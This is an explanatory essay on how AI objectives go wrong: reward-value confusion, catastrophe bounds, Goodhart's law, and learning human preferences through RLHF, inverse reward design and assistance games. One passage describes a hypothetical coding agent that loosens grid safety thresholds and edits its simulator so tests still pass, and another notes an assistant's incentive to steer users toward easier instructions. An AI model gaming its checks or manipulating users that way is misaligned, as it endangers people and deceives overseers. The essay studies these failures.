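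Marklund and colleagues' main theorem concerns a more natural kind of error, in which the proxy mixes up a state's reward with its value. A state's value includes the rewards expected to follow from it. In the example with ε = 1/100, if we set the value of the common state to 0, the value of the means is about 18.6 and the value of the goal is about 19.8. These values are close because the means is one step from the goal, even though their rewards are −1 and 20. The theorem shows that if the proxy blends reward with any fixed share of value, however small, the agent gets stuck at the means once M is large enough and ε small enough. With the numbers above, a share of a little over 6% is enough.

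Standard methods of learning rewards from people can produce this error. In one common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm is built on the assumption that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues considered people who judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. If each pair of clips shows two different single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the algorithm learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward function. In the three-state world, this traps the agent for every ε between 0 and 1 if M is above a threshold, which is only about 1.01 when ε is 1/100. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

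Video games provide some evidence of this. In a 2018 experiment, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because it was rewarded just for being close to the key. Similarly, in the 1990s, researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle closer to a destination, and it circled the destination without ever arriving.

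Marklund and colleagues think this failure is most likely when good states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay indefinitely at an unpleasant stepping stone toward them. Their example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Real therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. A system that has learned to value the one-minute exercise could repeat it indefinitely, especially since a cured patient stops coming and provides no more reward.

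Survival is similarly a means to other goods. A family may agree to another week on a ventilator because it gives the patient a chance of going home. If a system learns from many such choices that a week on a ventilator is good in itself, it may keep recommending another. Both conditions hold here, since a very sick patient may have little chance of good days at home, while another day on the machine is usually available. The comparison is imperfect, because many people value being alive for its own sake and a patient who goes home is still alive. A system that rewarded life equally at home and in the hospital would have no reason to prefer the ventilator. But hospital records usually contain much more information about patients in the hospital than about those who have left.

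The three-state result has no general version yet, and Marklund and colleagues concede that their exact definition of blending is probably too strict for real systems. Designers can also reward progress without creating a trap. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to add such rewards while leaving the ranking of policies unchanged. Their method helps a designer who already knows the true reward and wants to speed up learning, but not one trying to infer it from people's choices.

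### How much would a designer have to specify?

A video feed that loses two points of utility and an agent stuck on a ladder are minor failures. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked when an imperfect objective would lead to something much worse. They studied consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes the objective in advance. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

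They define catastrophe using two reference points. The first, V₀, is the best expected result from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes. Such an agent will usually achieve very little, as when a humanoid robot with random settings falls over and lies there. The second, V̄, is the best expected result from an agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues a goal unrelated to anyone's wishes. This agent could do far more damage because it is competent enough to rearrange the world. A catastrophe is any performance below a threshold, V†, that lies between the two.

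Their first theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that an objective must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for whichever outcome has the highest chance. D measures how far safe performance is from what an unrelated goal would achieve. If q is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the results from an unrelated goal, then

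D = V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q)).

The factor 1/p can be understood intuitively by treating the objective as a list of outcomes from best to worst. The agent goes down the list until it finds an outcome it can bring about, and the designer does not know in advance which outcomes are possible. If each has a one in a million chance of being possible, the agent will typically go through about a million of them, so the designer has to make sure that outcomes are safe very far down the list.

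The size of this minimum depends on the values of V†, q and p. If V† is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Any developer could supply that much, although doing so would not guarantee safety. Marklund and colleagues reach an impractically large figure for a coding agent by supposing that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of them. This may be too pessimistic, because the theorem depends on the information needed to pick out some safe outcome. That could be much less than a full description of one, since most of the details in a computer log have no bearing on safety.

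The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about another that is almost identical. Real systems generalise better. Marklund and colleagues proved a second version in which outcomes come in clusters and all outcomes in a cluster are equally good. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but they assume that an agent can reach either every outcome in a cluster or none, which seems doubtful for large and varied clusters.

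In their example of a catastrophe, a coding agent maintains the software that runs an electricity grid, and its objective is to have few outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score improves until a large part of the grid fails. A less capable agent would not have got its changes accepted. The designer could forbid this trick, but would also have to anticipate all the others.

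If too much capability is dangerous and too little is useless, there may be a good amount in between. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". They considered an agent that chooses its behaviour, P, to maximise

λ × (expected proxy score) − (distance of P from P₀),

where P₀ is a random choice among the best ignorant policies and λ is the strength of optimisation. When λ is close to 0 the agent behaves like P₀, and when λ is very large it cares only about the proxy. They proved that for any amount of information greater than zero, there is some proxy and some λ with which the agent does better than V₀. The only condition is that there is a chance of some of the best ignorant policies turning out better than others.

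This is encouraging but limited, because a designer cannot use the theorem to choose a proxy or λ, or to predict how large the improvement will be. The formula resembles standard RLHF, which, as Wang and colleagues describe, subtracts a penalty when the model differs too much from an earlier version of itself. Developers can also stop training early. Both methods give up some of the good that a more capable system might have done.

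*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), by the same researchers, uses different reference points. The upper one, B, is now the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The lower one, O, is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want, such as a Minecraft city that has turned into random blocks. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B. In one example, B is about 7.8 and O is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of what people had built up or would have gone on to build. A robot that breaks a vase ends up only slightly below B. By this standard, the feed that falls from 16 to 14.1 does harm, but it would be a serious catastrophe only if a feed unrelated to anyone's wishes would score not much lower than 14.1.

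### When does a proxy stay useful?

A system can make worse choices by searching harder, even if its proxy stays the same. Suppose a route planner scores each route by how much it predicts a driver will like it. Most routes differ by only a few points, and the predictions are good, except that a mapping error adds a random amount of up to 1,000 points to one route in ten thousand. If the planner picks the best of ten routes, it will encounter an error about once in a thousand trips. If it picks the best of a million, about a hundred will have inflated scores. It will almost always choose a route with one of the largest errors, and that route is likely to be little better than average.

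When errors are milder, searching harder keeps finding better routes. If true quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the average reflects true quality. A route that scores six points above average is about three points better than average, and one that scores ten points above is about five points better.

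Whether pursuing a measure harder makes things worse depends crucially on how often very large errors occur compared with very large amounts of true quality, or in statistical terms, which of the two has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that Goodhart's law is very weak when errors follow a normal distribution. The correlation between the measure and the goal goes to zero at higher and higher scores, but very slowly. When errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the correlation can become negative. They also constructed a case in which pushing the measure ever higher makes the expected goal fall without limit, even though the errors average zero.

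Errors can also depend on the goal. For example, a chatbot's worst answers might be the ones raters overestimate most. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that error and goal are independent and showed that how the two are linked affects how fast the goal declines. In the cases they studied, optimisation stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that nobody can check in advance whether this condition holds, because measuring the error would require a formula for the true goal. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

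Not knowing the tails justifies caution, but it is weaker evidence that the harmful case is the normal one. The results cover particular families of distributions, and some real measures cannot have enormous errors. For example, a star rating from one to five can be wrong by at most four stars. The scores of RLHF reward models usually have no fixed maximum, so their errors may not be limited in this way.

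Real systems also fall short of the perfect optimisers in these theorems. Maier and colleagues stress that training never fully achieves its objective, because data, computing power and the model are limited. They reasonably treat this as another gap between what developers want and what they get, but the same limits may leave a system near the top of the utility curve instead of at the far end. Many AI systems also stop learning once developers release them. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system is not explicitly optimising anything when people use it, but leave open whether it might behave as if it were.

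Finally, designers can change an objective that is going wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this can work even if the objective never mentions more than J attributes at once. At regular intervals, the designer tells the robot to raise the J attributes with the highest sensitivity. Utility is guaranteed to improve until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, provided that the robot moves slowly enough and gives up an omitted attribute only when this helps to raise a mentioned one. In the feed example, the designer would start with A and B and stop the system at (5, 5, 5, 5). Without the second condition, a robot might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

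This solution is difficult because the designer must know at every step how much each omitted attribute matters and how much of it is left. To stop the feed in time, the designer would have to notice that community wellbeing had dropped from 7 to 5, but they left wellbeing out of the objective because they could not measure it.

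## Why not simply give people what they prefer?

A designer who cannot measure people's wellbeing could let them judge it for themselves. A company that runs a video feed can ask users what they want to see (their stated preferences) or infer it from what they choose (their revealed preferences). Both can differ from what people would prefer if they were well informed (their informed preferences). For example, the woman with cancer refused morphine because she was wrong about its effects.

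John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for deferring to people in *On Liberty* (1859). People usually care more about their own wellbeing than anyone else does, and they know far more about their own feelings and circumstances. When society overrules them, it relies on general assumptions that may be wrong or may not fit their case.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to put numbers on preferences. They proved that if a person's preferences obey four axioms, a utility function can represent them, and the person always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. One axiom, completeness, requires the person to be able to rank any two options. Another, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The other two concern risk. Suppose a man prefers a seaside holiday to a city break, and a city break to staying at home. We can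 set the utility of the seaside at 1 and of home at 0. If he is indifferent between a certain city break and a gamble with a 70% chance of the seaside and a 30% chance of staying at home, the city break has a utility of 0.7.

AI researchers adopted much of this approach. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF is based on the assumption that people approximately maximise a reward, and that many papers on recommender systems presume the items users engage with are the ones they find most rewarding.

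Mill thought wellbeing was happiness and treated people's preferences as good evidence of it, so on his view better evidence can outweigh a preference. The economist John Harsanyi made the stronger claim that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for that person. If so, only another preference can outweigh a preference, so Harsanyi had to say which preferences count.

### Choosing and feeling

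*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, which is what the holiday gamble measures. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels. People can report it as it happens or from memory, but systematic errors in memory can lead them to prefer a plainly worse option.

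In an experiment by Kahneman's group, people held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for a minute. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for thirty more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. Asked which trial they would repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one. It included all the pain of the shorter trial and more, but it ended less painfully, and people remember how an experience ended better than how long it lasted.

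People also mispredict how they will feel. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) write in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* that people underestimate how well they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. A defender of preferences can reply that people in the cold-water experiment wanted the less painful trial and picked the wrong one. Such mistakes make choices worse evidence of what people want, but they do not refute the idea that wellbeing consists in getting what one really wants.

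Some people, however, choose what they expect to make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One question compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 and allowed about 6. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

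Across all the scenarios, the two answers matched 83% of the time, but the mismatches were lopsided. Leaving out students who expected no difference in happiness, 23% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1% the reverse. In the career scenario, 35% would choose a more practical career despite expecting to be happier following a passion, and 3% the reverse. For a free apple or orange, where little besides enjoyment was at stake, only 5% of answers conflicted.

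Mistaken predictions of happiness probably don't explain these choices, because the same people made the predictions and the choices with the same beliefs. Benjamin and colleagues found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped to explain the choices, although expected happiness was by far the best single predictor. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that these choices are not mistakes and that scientists have misunderstood what people want. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that some students were giving in to pressure from their parents. The choices were also hypothetical. Still, a system that maximised predicted happiness would overrule the career choices of more than a third of these students.

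Having to choose can also change how an outcome feels. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes Norma, who would like someone else to give her all of a sum of money. If she has to divide it herself, she feels responsible and splits it equally. Letting her hand the decision to someone who will reliably give her everything does not help, because she would feel responsible for that too. A planner who went by her choices would wrongly conclude that an equal split is best for her. The paper proposes using people's reports to find out what state of mind each option produces, and their choices to rank those states.

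### Paying people to leave social media

Weakness of will is a different problem, in which people know what they would rather do but don't do it. Someone who meant to go to bed at eleven may still be watching videos at one. Social media is convenient for studying this problem because researchers can compare the price users put on a platform with how they feel when they stop using it.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott and three other economists, describes a 2018 experiment with Facebook users. The typical user wanted about $100 to stay off the site for four weeks. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group to do so. This freed about an hour a day and raised their score on an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. Afterwards they used Facebook less than the comparison group and wanted less money to stay off it, so the original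 price may partly have reflected habit, or a failure to foresee what life without it would be like.

A much larger experiment found even smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. The six-week group's emotional state was better by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, though the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The average psychological intervention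 in one meta-analysis improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Participants spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other phone apps, so the experiment largely compared one app with another.

Neither experiment shows that the typical user is weak-willed. Both left out people who wanted a lot of money to leave, who may be the ones who would lose the most by leaving. People also use these platforms for reasons other than their mood, and in the 2018 experiment those who left Facebook knew less about the news. But if leaving a site makes people slightly happier on average, the $100 they wanted for leaving cannot measure how much happiness the site gives them.

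People can also rationally use a product that they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on TikTok or Instagram, with real money at stake. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The researchers also described a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at a university if two-thirds of its students signed up. Users wanted only $39 to leave if the other participants were leaving too. But they were willing to pay an average of $24 to have everyone's account deactivated, including their own. By this measure, 60% of TikTok users were worse off because TikTok existed. For Instagram the figures were $47, $37 and a payment of $6, and 46% of users were worse off.

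These answers are consistent because they compare different things. Let u(1, X) be a student's utility from using TikTok when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) the utility from staying off while they use it. Set utility in a world without TikTok to 0. The payment a user would need to leave while others stay is then u(1, X) − u(0, X), which averages $55, and the value of TikTok's existence to a user is u(1, X), which averages −$24. Average u(0, X) is therefore −24 − 55, or −$79. This means that staying off TikTok while others use it is $79 worse, on average, than having no TikTok at all, and using it recovers $55 of that loss. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

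Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report that the $24 rises to $43 when the average includes students who do not use TikTok. Students may have doubted that a mass deactivation would happen (in the Instagram survey they put the chance at about 45%), but those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. General hostility to phones or technology companies cannot explain the results either, because students put a large positive value on the existence of map apps. The figures may be lower for older people, who don't live on a campus where most people use the same app.

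A system that learned only from these students' choices would infer that TikTok was good for them. The students have a preference about whether TikTok exists, but none of them can act on it alone, so a designer would have to ask them what it is.

### Learning to want less

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person has it because the alternatives are out of reach. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the example of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water.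 They did not see this as a problem until they learned otherwise through a government programme, and then they began to demand better. Before the programme, an AI system that aimed to satisfy their preferences would have found little to improve.

Adapting to circumstances is often healthy, as when patients build good lives after a disability. Elster distinguished people who deliberately shape their wants to fit what is possible from people whose wants shrink without their noticing. Discounting adapted preferences also risks dismissing people who know what they are doing. The philosopher Uma Narayan argued that many women who veil in conservative communities are aware of the costs and have made the best bargain available to them. One useful test is whether people still prefer their situation once they have a real alternative. The women in Andhra Pradesh did not, but nobody could have learned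 this from a record of their earlier choices.

The problem is worse when the system that satisfies a want also helps create it, as in the extreme case of Parfit's addict. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that AI systems can persuade people and change their options while responding to their choices, so those choices are not independent evidence of welfare.

### Wants that reach beyond one's own life

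Preferences also cover things that have little to do with the wellbeing of the person who has them, as in Parfit's example of wanting a stranger to recover. One version is what Sen called "commitment", where someone knowingly chooses what is worse for them because they think it is right. A daughter who gives up a job abroad to care for her father may get what she prefers and still have a harder life. Harsanyi gave no weight to preferences based on malice, envy or sadism.

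One reply is to count only preferences about a person's own life, but it is hard to say which preferences those are, as in the case of the exile with the unlucky child. A simpler reply is that an assistant can have good reasons to help the daughter other than her wellbeing. This seems right, but it means that satisfying someone's preferences and making their life go better are different objectives, and a designer who wants both has to weigh them against each other.

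### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask us to imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option. If they valued the two equally, an extra $100 a year for moving should make them prefer to move, but it probably wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because a utility function gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

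Some decision theorists reply that people with such gaps are open to exploitation. Someone who has the option of staying with a small bonus (A+) might swap it for moving (B), since they prefer neither, and then swap B for staying without the bonus (A). They have lost the bonus and gained nothing. But a person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down, a rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from recent work in decision theory. After giving up A+, the person would refuse A. So having such gaps can be rational, and experiments suggest that real people have them.

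The would-be migrant may instead have a preference they have not discovered yet. In either case, an AI system that assigns each country a number will steer the person towards one of them before they have made up their mind.

### Which preferences should count?

The usual solution is to correct people's preferences before satisfying them, which the political theorist Robert Goodin called "laundering". In Harsanyi's version, the corrected preferences are those a person would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. Correcting preferences easily handles the cold-water trials and the woman who is wrong about morphine.

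It is much less clear how far the correction should go. If the woman vividly imagined dying at home, she might panic and ask to stay on the ward. Her panic could be a distortion, or she might need to feel it to appreciate the facts. Railton suggested asking what a fully informed version of a person would want for the person as they actually are, which avoids giving Griffin caviar he hasn't learned to like. But Connie Rosati and David Sobel doubted that any single person could be fully informed in the required sense. Someone who had been both a monk and a soldier might no longer be able to see either life as a monk or a soldier does, and their judgment might depend on which life came first.

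We cannot determine from people's behaviour which correction is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the same behaviour could come from someone pursuing their own preferences or someone trying to frustrate them. They would assume that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, and would give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer. This is reasonable, but the researcher has to supply the assumption, as in any proposal for an AI system to act on what people would want after ideal reflection.

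Choosing how to correct people's preferences is a bigger problem for Harsanyi's view than for Mill's. Harsanyi holds that wellbeing consists in satisfying corrected preferences, so there has to be a right correction, and choosing it because it leads to better lives would be circular. Mill treats preferences only as evidence of wellbeing, so a designer who follows him can make the corrections that clearly improve that evidence, such as giving people the facts or letting them sleep on a decision, and leave the rest open.

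### The case against "preferentism"

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preferentist" for four related theses that they find throughout alignment research. Most approaches assume at least two of them.

| Thesis | Main objections | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People approximately maximise a utility function that represents their preferences | People's errors are systematic, and some of their values have no common scale | Model people's limited thinking and their reasons |
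| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too | Rationality does not require complete preferences, and the theory does not say which preferences are acceptable | Build systems whose preferences are complete only within a task |
| Aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences | Preferences change, and they conflict across contexts | Aim for the ideal of a good assistant |
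| Aligning AI with many people means satisfying their combined preferences | The combined preferences may not track welfare or what is acceptable | Use standards that the people affected agree on |

Giving a system complete preferences only within each task is meant to stop it from manipulating its user. An assistant that earns a reward for each instruction it carries out, and adds these rewards up across tasks, has an incentive to persuade the user to give it easier instructions. The incentive disappears if the assistant has no preference between one series of instructions and another, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to build such a system at scale.

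The description of the field seems broadly accurate. Smart and colleagues judged that 53% of the 94 alignment papers they reviewed treated values as static. This fits the third thesis, but it is weak evidence because their annotators agreed on the question only about half the time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' most important objection is that a preference ranks one option above another without including the reason. Suppose a driver takes the coast road instead of the motorway. A route planner with only this information cannot determine what to suggest on a foggy day, because the driver may like the view or hate paying tolls. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options by several standards, such as beauty and cost, then weigh these against each other where they can, and then decide. Sums of rewards have a related weakness. If each reward depends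 only on the present situation, they cannot easily represent the wish to keep a promise, because whether an act keeps a promise depends on what was said earlier.

These are good reasons to stop treating preferences as the basis of alignment, but weaker reasons to stop consulting them. Even in the three-stage model, weighing the standards produces a preference ordering, though possibly an incomplete one. People's judgements would also have to determine what makes a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad critical review and do not claim a decisive argument for any one thesis.

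Asking for reasons can also reveal mistakes that choices hide, such as the woman's false belief about morphine.

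## How do AI systems learn what people value?

AI systems learn what people value mostly from their choices and ratings, and rarely from their reasons. To infer values from choices, designers have to assume something about how people choose. The most common assumption is that people tend to choose what they value more, but make random mistakes.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a driver takes the coast road instead of the motorway. If drivers never made mistakes, this would show that the driver valued the coast road more, but not by how much. The noisy-choice model, or "Boltzmann rationality", links the size of the difference to how often people choose each option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state it as

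P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)]),

where P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, E[U(c)] is its expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so we get a probability by dividing each option's value by the total for all the options. When β is 0 the choice is completely random, and when β is very large the person almost always picks the best option.

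With only two options, A and B, whose rewards are r(A) and r(B), the probability of choosing A is exp(βr(A)) divided by exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βr(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

For a given β, the probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. If β is 1, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. The formula also works in reverse, so if 90% of people prefer A, the gap must be about 2.2.

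This gap measures how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. If 99% of raters prefer an answer with better punctuation, the inferred gap is 4.6. If raters split 60 to 40 over whether a chatbot should encourage a patient to go home, the gap is only 0.4, though that choice matters far more to the patient.

### How the learned score trains a model

RLHF applies the comparison formula to pairs of responses or pieces of behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the version that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2017, which repeats three processes. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves a policy as it acts. The program selects pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour, and people choose the clip they prefer from each pair. The program then adjusts a second model, the reward model, so that the formula makes people's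 answers as probable as possible. If the reward model scores A one point above B but 90% of people prefer A, training widens the gap towards 2.2.

The reward model can then score responses that no person has seen, and developers train the language model to raise that score. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes the effect as "exponential tilting". With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the best possible result of training is

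new probability ∝ old probability × exp(λ × reward),

where λ is the strength of optimisation. Suppose a chatbot gives a blunt answer 90% of the time and a warm one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the warm answer two points higher. With λ at 1, training raises the warm answer's share to 45%. With λ at 2, it rises to 86%. The shares would be the same if the reward model had overrated the warm answer, which is how RLHF can amplify an error.

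Gans also argues that training a model towards one fixed set of preferences makes it less useful when people's goals differ or change. Training a model to make accurate predictions and applying preferences afterwards can be better, although this works less well if people struggle to use the predictions. The result is theoretical, and Gans did not test it on a language model.

Direct preference optimisation adjusts the language model directly from raters' comparisons, so developers no longer need a separate reward model. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* points out that methods based on comparisons are hard to audit, because nobody can easily see how one rater's choice affected a particular response. Smart and colleagues found that when alignment papers gave the number of raters, it was usually under 100, though one paper used 13,000.

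### Working backwards from behaviour

In RLHF, people judge what a system does, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what people do themselves. A reward function can guide a system in situations where copying people would not help. For example, a system that has learned that someone likes sea views can use this to choose a route in a new city, where a route copied from their home city would be useless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a system needs a reward function to do better than the people it observes.

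For example, a route planner might consider two hypotheses about a driver, that they love views or that they care only about time, and initially give each a probability of 50%. The coast road is worth one point more than the motorway to a driver who loves views, and one point less to a driver who cares only about time. With β at 1, the first kind of driver takes the coast road 73% of the time and the second kind 27% of the time. After the driver takes the coast road once, the planner should give a 73% probability to the hypothesis that they love views. This should rise to 88% after two such trips and 95% after three. But if the driver is actually avoiding tolls, both hypotheses are wrong, and more trips on the coast road will still raise the probability that the planner gives to a love of views.

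People's mistakes are often systematic, which can make them look like preferences. Someone who means to stop watching videos at eleven but watches until one every night appears to value the videos more than sleep. Some researchers have built systems that infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Others have built systems that infer goals from failed plans. These systems help with the mistakes their designers thought to include.

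Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two further problems. The first is that a robot that watches people make coffee every morning might learn to get coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring coffee to them. Giving the robot the goal of maximizing the person's reward easily fixes this. The second, harder problem is that someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot is left on the heat.

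### Treating a written objective as evidence

Designers can also be imperfect sources of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the objective a designer wrote as evidence about the true one. They assumed that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind:

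P(written objective, given the true one) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training).

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability of each possible true objective.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Alice writes an objective for a robot that has to reach a pot of gold. The objective rewards speed and penalises walking on grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and forgets that the robot might encounter lava. Suppose the robot starts with three equally likely hypotheses, in which crossing lava is worth −10, 0 or +10 points. Since the training maps had no lava, Alice's objective would have worked equally well under all three, and each still has a probability of one third. The robot then reaches some lava, and crossing it would save time worth two points. The lava itself is worth 0 on average,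 so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses despite its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot judge each path by the worst plausible hypothesis. Crossing is then worth −8 points, including the time saved, so the robot goes round.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a robot that plans for the worst when it is unsure what its designers intended. They used simulated grid worlds, without human designers. The robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took its objective literally, but every method did worse when the robot relied on a terrain classifier that had never seen lava. Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, so the researchers expected that robots would need to ask designers follow-up questions.

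The idea applies well to the hospital systems that learned from survival alone. The designers of the sepsis system excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, so their reward of +100 for survival is decent evidence of what they wanted for patients being treated to survive, but very weak evidence of what they wanted for dying patients. A system that accounted for this would request guidance before applying the reward to the woman with incurable cancer.

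An AI system can learn that people value more than survival only if its hypotheses include other objectives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the possible true objectives need not come from the same set as the ones a designer can write. A designer can therefore write a rule about blood pressure while the system considers that patients may also care about seeing their families, but someone still has to include that possibility in the system's hypotheses.

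### Learning the objective while helping

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The system has to learn this from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 to address inefficient teaching, because both players gain if the person teaches and the system learns.

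In one example, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that she strongly prefers them and makes 90, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

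*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot should conclude from a person's action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. A system that treated the action as an ordinary noisy choice would miss this.

Uncertainty also gives the system a reason to ask, which it would not have if it were certain. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that a patient would want a stronger painkiller, and that giving it is worth 10 if she would want it and −20 if she would not. Giving it without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If asking takes up patient time worth 1 and she answers correctly, asking first is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

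For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player has a blueprint of a house, and the assistant helps build the house without seeing the blueprint. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero did better by predicting the blueprint and the player's next actions separately, then planning with those predictions.

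With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human helper's at 4.0. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero removed the other extra blocks.

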